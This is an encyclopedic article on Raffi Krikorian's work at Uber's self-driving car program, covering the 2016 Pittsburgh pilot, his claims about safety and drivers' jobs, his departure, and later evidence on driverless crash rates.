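# Raffi Krikorian at Uber's self-driving program and his public statements on autonomous vehicles

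## Krikorian's job at Uber and the 2016 Pittsburgh pilot

Raffi Krikorian is an American software engineer and technology executive who worked on self-driving cars at the ride-hailing company Uber from March 2015 to early 2017. Before that he was a vice president of engineering at Twitter, where his team grew from one person to about 500, he told Gevorgyan in *Morning Coffee with Raffi Krikorian*. According to his Tech Policy Press contributor biography, *Raffi Krikorian*, he later became chief technology officer of the Democratic National Committee, then of Emerson Collective, which pursues social causes through investment and philanthropy, and then of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser.

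Krikorian became the public face of Uber's self-driving program in September 2016, when the company began giving rides in self-driving cars in Pittsburgh. In 2026 he published an essay in *The Atlantic* about crashing his own Tesla while its Full Self-Driving system was on. Much of his standing as a critic of such systems comes from his job at Uber.

Every car in Uber's 2016 Pittsburgh pilot carried a safety driver, a trained employee who sits behind the wheel of a test car and must take over when the system errs. Newspapers that year often called the cars "driverless," but a car is driverless only when nobody inside it has the job of taking over. Tesla's system is Level 2 on the scale engineers use to grade automation, which means that the car steers and brakes but the human must watch the road and remains responsible.

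### Building the center

Uber and Carnegie Mellon University announced the Advanced Technologies Center (ATC) on February 2, 2015. Uber (2015) presented it as a partnership in which the company's staff would work with faculty and students on mapping, vehicle safety and autonomy, partly at the university's National Robotics Engineering Center. *Uber’s First Self-Driving Fleet Arrives in Pittsburgh This Month* (Chafkin, 2016) reported that Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, had also flown to Pittsburgh near the end of 2014 to recruit. His main recruit was John Bares, who had run the robotics center for 13 years before founding his own company. Bares turned Kalanick down three times before joining in January 2015.

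Within months Uber had hired about 40 of Carnegie Mellon's researchers and scientists. The university responded in a statement, carried by the local news site TribLIVE, that it was still finalizing the partnership and that its robotics center had "a bright future". That September Uber gave the university $5.5 million for a faculty chair and three fellowships.

Krikorian arrived about a month after the center opened, as one of its first 50 hires. He told Aupperlee in *How Uber built self-driving cars in Pittsburgh*, a Tribune-Review account from late 2016, that he found five Ford Fusions in pieces on the shop floor, "like a weird operating table". He said Uber hired roboticists first, then looked for people from companies such as Google, Facebook and Amazon who had built large software products and could release code quickly. Krikorian fitted that description, since his group at Twitter had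 released new work 100 times a day. The center also hired aerospace engineers, whom he valued because they designed systems to stay controllable when something fails. In August 2015 it added two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, who had just shown they could hack into a moving Jeep, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Plans for Driverless Cars, Hires Hacking and Robotics Experts* (2015).

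Aupperlee's newspaper built a database of more than 300 ATC employees, excluding drivers, from their LinkedIn profiles. More than a third had come from technology companies, about 13 percent from robotics companies and about 12 percent from universities and education nonprofits. These shares are rough. Pittsburgh's mayor put the staff at 500, which Uber did not dispute, so the database may have missed many employees. The newspaper also counted Carnegie Mellon's robotics center as a robotics company, which splits the university's contribution between two categories. Still, the figures support Krikorian's description of a software organization built around a core of roboticists.

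### What Krikorian ran

Krikorian had no doctorate in robotics and recalled that everyone else on the team he joined had one. Itel.am, an Armenian technology site, reported his title on hiring as "Engineering Lead". He told Gevorgyan that at first nobody knew quite what to do with him. He took charge of the data centers, the back-end engineering and the cars' connectivity, or "everything except the robot itself". Later he helped design the hiring process and organize the teams. He summed up the role as building teams and "advising leadership", which suggests he did not lead the program. He gave the interview years later and was imprecise about dates, referring to his "first few years" in a job that lasted about two, but his account of his duties agrees with records from the time.

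The best of those records is the senior staff list that Aupperlee printed. It names Bares as director of the center and Anthony Levandowski as vice president for engineering and head of the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), the wider division. Krikorian is listed as "Software Director & Pittsburgh Site Lead".

*Uber riders in Pittsburgh get a taste of driverless future* (Kang, 2016), an Associated Press story on the September 2016 launch, called Krikorian director of the ATC. So did *Uber Debuts Self-Driving Cars in Pittsburgh* (Toh, 2016), which drew on Reuters. Reporters probably turned "site lead" into "director" because he led the Pittsburgh site and spoke for it. Uber may also have introduced him as director. Bares was still speaking for the center earlier in 2016, when he told TribLIVE about its recruiting.

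Others ranked above the Pittsburgh leadership. Fortune (2015) reported in June that Brian McClendon, a former head of Google Maps, would oversee the operation. Levandowski took over all of Uber's self-driving work after the company bought his truck startup, Otto, in August 2016. According to Morris (2017), Eric Meyhofer, listed as engineering lead in Pittsburgh, replaced Levandowski in April 2017. Krikorian had already stepped down in February as "senior director of engineering", his title in Marinova's (2017) *Former Uber Self-Driving Engineering Exec Got a New Role at the DNC*.

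Electrek's *Former Uber self-driving chief crashes his Tesla on FSD, exposes supervision problem* later described Krikorian as the former head of the division, and he himself spoke to Gevorgyan of "running self-driving at Uber". That is defensible as shorthand for leading the software work and the main test site, since the cars were in Pittsburgh. As a description of his rank, it is wrong for at least his last six months, when Levandowski headed the division, and doubtful for the time before. Krikorian can speak with authority about how the cars and the test operation worked, but company strategy was largely in other hands, and the public statement that opened the pilot carried the names of Levandowski and Kalanick.

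### How the car worked

Krikorian gave his fullest explanation of the technology to Popular Science's *Pitt Stop*. He started with the laser scanner, or lidar, spinning on the roof. The scanner sweeps 64 beams around the car and times their reflections to measure the distance to each surface. A pulse that returns after 100 billionths of a second has traveled 30 meters, so the object is 15 meters away. Enough of these measurements make a three-dimensional picture of the street.

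Uber used the same kind of data to make maps in advance. Its mapping vehicles drove each area several times, until the engineers could identify the permanent background. Commercial maps were inadequate. Krikorian told Aupperlee that the cars needed maps accurate "to a centimeter, effectively". About 12 percent of the employees in the newspaper's database worked on mapping.

The car then had to find its place on the map, a step called localization. According to Chafkin, satellite positioning was accurate only to within about 10 feet, which is roughly the width of a traffic lane. Encoders on the wheels helped by recording how far each wheel had turned, which was used to measure how far the car had traveled. Small errors in that measurement add up over a trip, so the car also needed fixed points to check against. A liquid-cooled computer in the trunk compared the sensor readings with the stored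 map, and Uber aimed to locate the car to within an inch.

Because the cars depended on landmarks, they had trouble on bridges, which Krikorian openly acknowledged. "Bridges are really hard," he told Chafkin. Pittsburgh has more than 440 of them. A bridge has no buildings alongside it, so the car's scan has little to match with the map. On Chafkin's ride, the car handed control back to the safety driver while crossing the Allegheny River. MIT Technology Review's *What to Know Before You Get In a Self-driving Car* (2016) describes a more serious incident. Its reporter, invited to take the driver's seat, was waiting in traffic on a bridge when the car began to steer toward the oncoming lane, and the engineer alongside shouted to grab the wheel. The reporter could only guess that the cause was either a software bug or the open space on both sides.

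Once the car had determined its location, it could ignore the background and analyze what remained, using machine learning. Employees went through hours of video, radar and laser data, marking traffic signals, pedestrians and cyclists. Engineers used these labeled examples to train classifiers, programs that assign an object to a category such as "bicycle". The background could also change. Krikorian gave the example of a tree-lined road, which produces different laser readings after the leaves have fallen.

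In Krikorian's account, the last step was prediction, which depended on the object's category. A bicycle moves in ways that a parked van does not, so a car that has recognized a bicycle can estimate where it will go next. Krikorian ranked perception as the hardest problem and prediction as the second hardest. Raj Rajkumar, a Carnegie Mellon roboticist whose laboratory General Motors funded, doubted that these steps amounted to understanding. He told MIT Technology Review that people comprehend and reason before they act, whereas automated vehicles "are just programmed to do certain things for certain scenarios". The magazine's reporter gave the example of a driver who sees a toy in the road and concludes that a child may be nearby. Krikorian also acknowledged that some cases were unsolved. His usual example was a row of ducks crossing the street, and he said it would take a long time to settle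 how the car should respond to such things.

*Uber Starts Testing Four Self-Driving Cars on Pittsburgh Streets* (Rash, 2016) lists the cars' equipment as 20 cameras, seven lasers, three inertial measurement units (which sense changes in motion) and radar covering every direction. Kang's report gives seven cameras and 20 lasers, which looks like the same figures swapped.

### The pilot

Uber confirmed in May 2016 that it was testing self-driving cars on Pittsburgh's streets. In *Steel City's New Wheels* (2016), the company promised that a trained driver would monitor the car whenever it drove itself. Employees commuted in the cars, including Krikorian, who said he called one every morning to take him to the office. Uber then opened the cars to passengers on September 14, 2016.

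Toh and Rash both reported that only four Ford Fusions would carry passengers at the start, although KCUR's *What It's Like To Ride In A (Nearly) Self-Driving Uber* (2016) described fourteen idling outside the center. The Volvo SUVs that Chafkin had described in August were not ready and appeared on the streets in October.

Uber invited its "most loyal" Pittsburgh customers to join the pilot. *Self-Driving Uber Cars Hit the Road in Pittsburgh*, Robotics 24/7's reprint of the company's statement, puts their number at about 1,000, while KCUR puts it at a couple of thousand. Customers who had opted in ordered an ordinary uberX between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m., and Uber sent a self-driving car if one was available. Even the lower estimate means 250 invited customers for each car, so ordinary drivers must have answered most of their requests. Self-driving trips were free, compared with the usual local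 rate of $1.30 a mile. Up to two passengers could ride in the back, where a tablet showed them the street as the car's sensors registered it.

Two Uber employees sat in the front seats. The safety driver kept fingertips on the wheel while the other employee watched a laptop and took notes for the engineers. Kurt Myers, a deputy secretary at Pennsylvania's transportation department, told Kang that state law required a licensed driver in the driver's seat but did not require anyone to touch the steering wheel.

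On a Reuters ride of about an hour during the Pittsburgh pilot, Uber employees intervened every few miles. The number of interventions is a poor measure of the system's failures because company protocol required some of them, including those to let pedestrians cross, get through a construction zone and turn left across traffic. The driver on KCUR's ride steered around a parked car by hand but said the system could have managed it. When the car drove itself, it was cautious. It would not turn right on a red light, and it waited behind a parallel-parking car instead of going around. Picking up and dropping off passengers was even harder, an official said in *Testing the driverless Uber* (2016), an AFP report, because the car looked for a completely safe place to stop and often there was none.

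Krikorian liked to call Pittsburgh the "double black diamond of driving", after the marking for the most difficult ski slopes. He argued that a car that could handle the city's narrow streets, old signs and bad weather could handle most other cities. When the pilot began, the cars had not yet driven in heavy snow and ice there.

He presented all this as research, telling Aupperlee, "We are firmly in R&D phase." Part of what he wanted to learn concerned people. When Popular Science asked how long it would be before driverless rides became the norm, he listed technology and regulation as obstacles, then asked whether the average user would get into a car with no driver and whether the average commuter would drive next to one. The cabin design reflected that interest, with a tablet to explain the car to passengers. They were not supposed to chat with the safety drivers, because Uber meant eventually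 to do without them. But every ride in the pilot had a safety driver, so it could show how people reacted to a supervised car but very little about how they would react with nobody in the driver's seat. Outside the cars, a pickup driver following one kept giving it the thumbs-up, while a bystander gave another the middle finger.

### Whether it was the first

On August 19, WNYC's *Uber To Roll Out Self-Driving Cars In Pittsburgh* (2016) described Uber's coming service as the "first-ever" self-driving fleet open to everyday customers. But on August 25, nuTonomy, a software company that had grown out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began its own trial in Singapore, 20 days before Uber's launch. Korosec (2016), in *Self-Driving Taxis Hit the Streets of Singapore*, reported it as the first public self-driving taxi service.

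The two trials were similar. According to DW's *World's first self-driving cabs* (2016), NuTonomy started with six cars and invited selected residents to book free rides by phone. Like Uber, it kept backup drivers in the cars. It operated only in one-north, a business district where it had been testing since April, so Uber can fairly claim to have covered more of a city, but not to have been the first to carry members of the public.

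Uber's launch announcement described the world's first "Self-Driving Ubers", a claim that didn't depend on whether another company had launched earlier. Kang correctly reported that day that Uber was the first company to make self-driving cars available to the public in the United States. Krikorian's biography at Tech Policy Press credits him with leading the rollout of "the first passenger-carrying self-driving car fleet", without specifying the country.

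## What he said about safety and drivers' jobs

In 2016 Krikorian argued for self-driving cars mainly on the grounds that they would save lives. When Popular Science asked whether Uber was building them to avoid falling behind its competitors, he replied that driving was "a pretty dangerous thing". He said that more than a million people died in car accidents each year and that human error caused 90 percent of those accidents. Uber provided about five million rides a day, so he regarded road safety as partly Uber's problem.

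Five million rides a day is about 1.8 billion a year, so even a small reduction in the risk of each ride would prevent many injuries. There were also good reasons to expect a reduction. A computer is never drunk, distracted or tired, as Kalra and Paddock noted in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organization RAND. Alcohol was a factor in 41 percent of fatal crashes in the United States, distraction in 10 percent and fatigue in 2.5 percent.

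Uber's test cars had not had even a minor collision in Pittsburgh between May and August 2016, but Krikorian told Chafkin that an accident was bound to happen: "It's coming." He told Popular Science that after the first accident, Uber would make sure everyone was safe and then investigate. Engineers would study the logs, run simulations and look for data that could teach the system to handle the situation better. In the published interview, which the magazine condensed, he did not discuss who would pay for the damage or whether Uber would stop testing.

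He also expected self-driving cars to reduce congestion, because Uber could plan how they moved people around a city. Kalanick made the best-known promise of cheaper travel, telling Chafkin that a driverless Uber would eventually cost less per mile than a private car, even on long rural trips. The Pittsburgh pilot could not test that because its self-driving rides were free.

Waymo grew out of Google's self-driving project and runs the leading driverless taxi service. Its cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. That is far less efficient than the fleet Krikorian described. It does not show that driverless taxis cause more congestion than the services they replace, because human ride-hailing drivers also travel empty between fares.

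### What the human-error figure means

The best-known source for figures like Krikorian's 90 percent is the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its *Traffic Safety Facts 2015* (2015) drew on investigations of 5,470 crashes, weighted to represent about 2.2 million nationwide. For each crash, investigators identified a "critical reason", the last failure in the chain of events leading to it. They attributed that failure to the driver in 94 percent of crashes, to a vehicle component in about 2 percent and to the environment, such as a slick road, in another 2 percent.

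NHTSA warned that the critical reason was "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash". People who cite the number often ignore the warning, as Streetsblog USA complained in *The 94% Error* (2020). Suppose a driver glances at a phone and hits a pedestrian on a wide, unlit road with no crosswalk nearby. The critical reason would be the driver's failure to see the pedestrian. The statistic leaves out street lighting, a lower speed limit or a crosswalk, any of which might also have prevented the collision.

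Others besides Krikorian read the figure as a measure of cause. Kalra and Paddock wrote that human errors caused more than 90 percent of crashes. NHTSA did not follow its own advice either. Visual Expert, a website on human perception and accidents, found that the agency's web page on automated vehicles attributed 94 percent of serious crashes to human error.

The number of crashes a machine would prevent depends on how many human errors it avoids and how many new ones it makes, so even a correct figure for human error is not enough to predict it. If 94 of 100 crashes ended with a driver's mistake, and a machine avoided half of those 94 but caused 20 that a person would have avoided, the total would fall to 73, a worthwhile reduction, but of 27 percent rather than 94 percent.

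Krikorian also applied the percentage to deaths worldwide, though NHTSA had studied American crashes. The United States accounted for only about 32,000 of the million or more deaths. Uber's drivers, who drive for a living, are presumably drunk less often than drivers in general, so automating their rides would prevent fewer crashes than the national figures suggest.

### The "no injuries" record

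In his 2026 *Atlantic* essay, Krikorian wrote that Uber's early pilot programs had "no injuries" in the two years he ran the division. He mentioned this as professional background and did not claim that it proved the cars were safe. A reader could easily take it as evidence of safety, though, and Kalra and Paddock's method shows how much driving such evidence would require.

Suppose a car has probability F of an injury-causing failure on any given mile. The probability that it drives n miles without one is (1 − F)^n, which is very close to e^(−Fn) when F is small. To be 95 percent confident that a car's true failure rate is below F, the tester needs it to drive enough miles without such a failure that a car with rate F would have at most a 5 percent chance of doing the same. Setting e^(−Fn) equal to 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/F.

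American drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so F is 0.00000077 and n is about 3.9 million miles. Many injuries go unreported, and using an estimate that includes them, 103 per 100 million miles, lowers the requirement to about 2.9 million miles. A single injury during testing would raise the requirement from 3.9 million miles to about 6.2 million. For deaths, which are much rarer, the same method requires 275 million miles without a death.

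Uber was probably far below even the lowest of these thresholds. Paddock said in a 2016 statement, carried by Automotive Fleet, that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, and that this had taken several years. Uber began road testing in Pittsburgh that May, and Krikorian left the following February. Uber would have needed about 38 cars, each averaging 25 miles an hour for 15 hours a day, every day, to cover 3.9 million miles in those nine months, and it opened the pilot with four cars for passengers.

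Even 1.3 million miles would have shown little about safety. Human drivers average about one reported injury over that distance, and would have roughly a 37 percent chance of none. Google's cars had driven that far by 2015 and had been in 11 crashes, two of them with injuries. Researchers who compared them with human drivers could not tell which had the lower injury rate.

Uber's cars also carried safety drivers who took over every few miles, so a clean record reflects the software and the drivers together, however many miles the cars drove. The record reflects well on the drivers Uber trained, and Krikorian can fairly take some credit for that, but it is little evidence of how the cars would have performed alone. It also covers only his time at the company, which ended before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

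### The record of driverless cars

Waymo has since driven far enough to test the safety argument properly. The most useful study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by auto insurers. It compared about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024 with about 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same urban areas and years. It excluded freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time.

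Crash reports for self-driving cars and human drivers were difficult to compare because federal rules required companies to report even trivial contact, while human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They ignored damage to expensive sensors, which can make a minor bump costly to repair. They judged that 22 percent of the 736 crashes across all companies met this standard. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes while driverless, or about 1.3 per million miles.

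That rate was 68 percent lower than the human one. The rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The mileage data came from Waymo. The researchers' judgments about which crashes to count were subjective, although at least two of the three had to agree on each one. But the overall difference is too large for a few disputed cases to eliminate.

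Waymo's own analysis covers more driving and gives similar results. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes with any reported injury than human drivers in the same areas. In September, when the analysis covered more than 270 million miles in five cities, Waymo reported the same reduction, along with 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. It calculated that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. Those figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes and that human drivers would have had more than 1,000.

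Krikorian began his argument with deaths, but the evidence on them is much thinner. At the 2013 national rate, 270 million miles of human driving would produce about three deaths. Noema reported in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026) that crashes involving driverless Waymos had killed two people, and that Waymo's car was not at fault in either case. The difference between two deaths and an expected three is too small to support a conclusion. The crashes also show one limit of the human-error argument, which is that a driverless car cannot remove the errors of the people driving around it. One of the crashes began when someone going about 98 miles an hour in downtown San Francisco hit another vehicle.

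Driverless cars also make mistakes that few people would. Noema described a Waymo that sank into wet concrete after classifying it as road, and an empty Waymo that drove into high water in San Antonio. In June 2026 Waymo recalled the software on all its cars and suspended highway driving after several cars entered stretches closed for construction.

David Zipper, a critic of the industry's safety claims, argued in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (January 2026) that nobody yet knew the answer, though he accepted that there were valid reasons to think they could be. The IIHS study, published six months later, resolves much of his doubt about Waymo on the city streets where it operates. It does not resolve his doubt about other companies, which do not publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. The early signs for Tesla are poor, with Fortune (2026) reporting in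 February that its robotaxis had a safety record four to eight times worse than that of human drivers.

Krikorian was right that a computer could drive more safely than people, at least on some roads, but his 90 percent figure was never good evidence for this. The evidence that now exists comes from a competitor's cars.

### Drivers' jobs

Self-driving cars threatened the jobs of Uber's drivers, and Krikorian discussed this in public more than a year before the pilot. At a 2015 talk in Pittsburgh to about 30 people, including startup founders and city council members, he said he thought a lot about automation taking "jobs from other people". BuzzFeed reported that he struggled with this ethical question, but he then said, "I'm not worried about taking away jobs."

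He reasoned that earlier automation had not left people without work, and that if machines took over more tasks, "we would just figure out other things" to do. He suggested education as one problem people could work on.

This is a reasonable argument about total employment over a long period, but it does not answer the question he had raised about the people whose jobs disappear. An economy can recover all the jobs it loses even if a 55-year-old driver never earns as much again. Krikorian went from talking about "other people" to talking about "we" without saying who would pay for retraining or support drivers while they looked for work.

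Krikorian's most quoted remark on the subject came in August 2016, and some reports took it out of context. Business Insider's *Uber CEO Travis Kalanick says its self-driving cars will create more jobs* quoted Krikorian as saying the goal was to "wean us off" having drivers in the cars, and presented this as a threat to everyone who drove for Uber. Daring Fireball's *Uber to Begin Testing Self-Driving Cars in Pittsburgh* (2016) quoted more of Chafkin's article, in which the remark follows a description of the two employees in the front seats and the tablet in the back. Krikorian was explaining why Uber did not want passengers "talking to our safety drivers". The Week's *Uber to launch self-driving cars to pick up passengers in Pittsburgh* correctly read the remark as a plan to phase out the backup drivers.

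The distinction matters for quoting him accurately, but it would not have reassured many Uber drivers, because a car that no longer needs a safety driver does not need an ordinary driver either. Chafkin wrote that the program's purpose was to replace Uber's more than one million human drivers as quickly as possible, and Toh reported that Uber planned to eventually replace many of its 1.5 million drivers.

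Kalanick denied that this would reduce the number of drivers. He told Business Insider that Uber had about 30,000 active drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area and might one day have a million cars there. He said autonomous cars would be unable to handle some places and conditions, so he could imagine 50,000 to 100,000 people driving alongside them. He also expected new jobs in maintaining the cars.

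In Kalanick's example, humans drive 5 to 10 percent of the cars, so the network would have to grow 10 to 20 times, from 30,000 cars to between 300,000 and 600,000, just to keep the number of drivers level. If it tripled to 90,000 cars, there would be work for only 4,500 to 9,000 drivers. Kalanick thought driverless rides would become very cheap, which could make the network grow rapidly, but those rides would also compete with human drivers wherever both could operate.

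Critics objected to the possible loss of work and to the terms on which drivers were helping Uber. At a conference in October 2016, the writer Douglas Rushkoff argued that Uber had its drivers "doing R&D" for the cars that would replace them, and that they would own the results of that research if they owned the company (Kokalitcheva 2016, *Not Everyone Agrees On the Future of Uber Drivers*). Kalanick had already confirmed part of this when he told Chafkin that Uber could use data from the roughly 100 million miles its drivers and riders logged each day to improve its self-driving maps and navigation. Rachel Holt, who ran Uber's ride-hailing business in the United States and Canada, said at the conference where Rushkoff spoke that there would "always" be a combination of human drivers and self-driving cars.

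Uber's current chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, has been less reassuring about the long term. In September 2025 he predicted that Uber would have more human drivers and couriers for another five to seven years because the business was growing so fast. But in 10 to 15 years, the loss of drivers' jobs would be "a real issue", according to Slashdot's *Uber CEO Says Robotaxis Could Displace Drivers in 10 To 15 Years* (2025), which quoted a later Business Insider report. That would be between 2035 and 2040, which roughly matches BuzzFeed's suggestion in 2015 that drivers' jobs might be at risk in 20 to 30 years.

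Waymo completed about 51,000 driverless rides a day in California in September 2026, according to Hubbard. If a full-time driver completes 20 rides a day, that equals the daily work of about 2,500 drivers. The number of jobs lost is probably smaller, because some of those passengers would otherwise have driven themselves, taken a bus or stayed home.

Some of the maintenance jobs that Kalanick predicted also exist. *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026) describes former drivers for Lyft, Uber's main US competitor, who now inspect, charge and clean Waymo's cars at a depot in Nashville. One strongly preferred the new job, partly for its consistent hours. Another missed talking to passengers but still liked the new job more than driving. Lyft, which runs the depot, arranged the interviews, so these workers may be more satisfied than most.

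Depots offer few jobs to former drivers. Waymo's second Nashville depot, the company's largest, was to serve a whole fleet with about 70 full-time workers, half of them former ride-hailing drivers. It is unclear whether these jobs pay as well as driving did, or how driverless competition affects the earnings of people who still drive.

Krikorian does not appear to have publicly revised his 2015 view. His *Atlantic* essay discusses who bears the consequences when an automated system fails, but it does not mention people who lose work to automation.

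## How fast to deploy, and why he left Uber

Krikorian does not seem to have given a public date for driverless service while he worked at Uber. A month into the job, he told Itel.am (2015) that his projects were "5-10 years away" and that he did not know when self-driving cars would reach the market. He would not confirm that he was working on them, although Uber had announced the Pittsburgh center almost three months earlier. His range, 2020 to 2025, was therefore not strictly a forecast for self-driving cars, but it would have been a good one, because Waymo's driverless cars were covering millions of miles within that period.

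In September 2016, Krikorian told Popular Science that making driverless rides the default at Uber would be "a long road". Better software would not be enough, he said, because regulators and the public also had to be ready. Late that year he still described the center's work as research, and he told Aupperlee that Uber had not yet decided whether to move to full production.

But he still developed the cars quickly. The center went from disassembled Fords to carrying passengers in about 18 months, before its cars had driven in heavy snow. He was cautious about removing the safety driver but comfortable putting members of the public in the back seat much earlier.

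### Kalanick's case for speed

Kalanick had a commercial reason to hurry, because a competitor that removed the driver could charge less. According to Government Technology, he said at a 2014 conference that Uber could be expensive because customers were also paying for "the other dude in the car".

Kalanick made the rest of the argument in an August 2016 interview with Carson, *Travis Kalanick on Uber's bet on self-driving cars*. He said self-driving cars were certain to arrive because they would save a million lives a year and greatly reduce traffic, and that several companies were already working on them. If one of those companies got there first and built a cheaper or better ride network, he said, "then Uber is no longer a thing". He said Uber had to be at least "tied for first" and admitted that it was still catching up.

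Kalanick said he could already offer self-driving in a desert with no pedestrians or oncoming traffic, but not anywhere that people wanted to go. Some of the necessary technology had yet to be invented. He expected it to take years, but less than a decade, which was close to Krikorian's range. They disagreed more about the obstacles. Kalanick told Carson that it was "all about the tech", because many places around the world would welcome the cars once they worked, whereas Krikorian treated regulation and public acceptance as separate problems.

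Kalanick's argument is a good reason to spend heavily on research but a weaker one to launch early, because a competitor could undercut Uber only with a car that needed no driver. Road tests help engineers find faults, but a company can run them without passengers or a public launch.

### Otto and Levandowski

When Uber bought Otto for about $680 million in August 2016, Kalanick put Levandowski in charge of the self-driving program. Levandowski had helped build Google's first self-driving car. Anand writes in *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* that Levandowski was the program's fourth leader in less than two years and shared Kalanick's desire to move the technology from research to the market.

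A few weeks after the Pittsburgh pilot opened, Levandowski told the engineers to prepare cars to run in San Francisco with nobody behind the wheel by January 2017. Anand found the goal in an internal planning document. The deadline left about three months for what Krikorian had just called a long road. Some engineers thought the goal was too aggressive, and Uber settled for a copy of the Pittsburgh pilot, with safety drivers. Anand did not name the engineers, so it is unclear whether Krikorian was among them.

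By late March 2017 at least 19 people had left the division. Morris (2017), in *Uber Suspends Arizona Self-Driving Tests after Crash*, took that figure from the technology site Recode and summarized the complaints behind the departures. Former Otto employees wanted to spend more time on trucks. Engineers who had come from Carnegie Mellon disliked the change of leadership, and staff questioned the ethics of deploying systems without thorough testing while Levandowski pushed for public demonstrations. Nineteen people would be only about 4 percent of a staff of 500, but they included some of Uber's most experienced engineers.

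### Three accounts of his departure

Krikorian first explained his departure from Uber in an email to employees in early 2017. Itel.am, citing Recode, reported that he wanted time for his family as they moved to California. He said he might return in a different role and would then work out where he could "best help the ATG".

In October 2017, when Krikorian was working for the Democratic National Committee, Itel.am asked him whether leaving Uber had been a tough decision. "No, I did everything I set out to do," he replied. He said he hated stagnancy and liked to move on after a milestone, which at Uber had been the launch of the first self-driving fleet.

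In an October 2019 interview, Krikorian told Gevorgyan that he had quit over the pace of the work. Kalanick had mostly left him alone at first, then began paying attention because he thought the work was going too slowly, and the two clashed. "Being that fast was dangerous and I didn't want to do it anymore," Krikorian said. He also said that while watching Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, he had thought about quitting to find a job that would help remove Trump from office.

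These accounts are mostly compatible. Krikorian could have moved house, reached a milestone, wanted to enter politics and disagreed with his boss in the same winter. Even his offer to return fits the 2019 account if he was willing to help under different leadership. Executives also rarely criticize their chief executive in a farewell email.

The October 2017 answer is harder to reconcile with the later one. Krikorian described an easy decision at a natural stopping point, even though Levandowski had left Uber by then and Kalanick was no longer chief executive. He may still have had reasons to be discreet. Kalanick remained on the board, Uber was fighting a lawsuit from Waymo over its self-driving technology, and former employees of the center had told Aupperlee that nondisclosure agreements prevented them from commenting. But of the three accounts, only the one from 2019 mentions safety,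 and he gave it after the Tempe death, when Uber's haste had become much easier to criticize.

The reports also give different dates for his departure. King (2017), in *Everyone Who Has Left Uber in the Last Few Months*, lists it as March 15. The Itel.am report says he emailed employees "on Monday" and that news of Waymo's lawsuit arrived the day of the report. Waymo sued on Thursday, February 23, according to Business Insider's *UBER IN CRISIS*, so he probably sent the email on February 20. Marinova reported that he stepped down in February and announced it on Twitter in March, which explains both dates. Because the email probably came before the lawsuit, he is unlikely to have resigned in response to it.

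### The San Francisco launch

Uber began its San Francisco pilot on December 14, 2016, without the state permit for testing autonomous vehicles. It told customers that the cars drove themselves, but according to KQED, it argued that they did not meet California's definition of an autonomous vehicle, and so did not need the permit, because they required an operator in the driver's seat.

On the first day, a taxi's dashboard camera filmed one of the cars running a red light. The next morning, Worland (2016) reported in *Uber’s Self-Driving Car Ran a Red Light in San Francisco* that Uber blamed the human driver. The company suspended the driver and presented the incident as a reason to build self-driving cars. In February 2017 the New York Times reported that the car had been driving itself. Fortune (2017) added that the mapping program had missed at least six red lights and that the cars could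 not safely handle bike lanes. The safety driver should still have stopped the car, but Uber had told the public only about the driver's error.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles demanded that Uber apply for a permit, and Uber refused. On December 21 the department moved to revoke the registrations of 16 cars, saying Uber had not properly marked them as test vehicles, according to *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads* (Thanawala, 2016). Uber took the cars off the state's roads after one week and sent some to Arizona. It returned to San Francisco in March 2017 on a smaller scale. Krikorian had been right to count regulation as a separate obstacle, though Uber could have avoided this one by applying for the permit.

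Krikorian does not appear to have commented publicly on the launch or the red lights at the time, so there is no known public objection from him to support the 2019 account. His silence does not mean he approved, since he led the Pittsburgh site and had no evident role in San Francisco.

### The leaked intervention figures

In March 2017 Recode obtained internal reports on how often Uber's safety drivers had to take over. The company's 43 cars drove 20,354 miles in autonomous mode in the week ending March 8, according to Engadget's *Uber's self-driving car tests aren't going as well as planned* (2017). They averaged 0.8 miles between interventions, slightly worse than the 0.9 miles in late January, when Krikorian was still there. *Uber Sharply Lags Competition in Self-Driving Progress* (Morris, 2017) reported that drivers had to prevent a serious accident about once every 200 miles. That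 comes to about 100 times that week, or more than twice per car.

The rate of these serious interventions had improved significantly. But Uber had quadrupled its weekly mileage from about 5,000 miles in early February, so it was expanding quickly while its cars still depended heavily on their drivers.

Morris suggested that Pittsburgh's difficult streets partly explained the poor results. The Arizona figures that Anand obtained weaken that explanation. On Scottsdale Road, a straight street with several lanes, the cars averaged 0.67 miles between interventions. They did better on a loop at Arizona State University, averaging 1.3 miles between interventions, with none that Uber classed as critical in 449 miles. Uber's cars were struggling on Scottsdale Road, a much simpler place to drive than Pittsburgh, although Krikorian used to say that a car able to drive in Pittsburgh could drive anywhere.

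Business Insider compared Uber's 0.8 miles with Waymo's rate of one disengagement per 5,000 miles, a more than 6,000-fold difference, but the two companies counted different things. Uber's count could include the car handing back control near the end of a trip. Waymo reported 124 disengagements over about 636,000 miles in California but left out routine ones, which it said numbered in the "many thousands" a year. If that meant 10,000, Waymo's drivers would have taken over about once every 60 miles.

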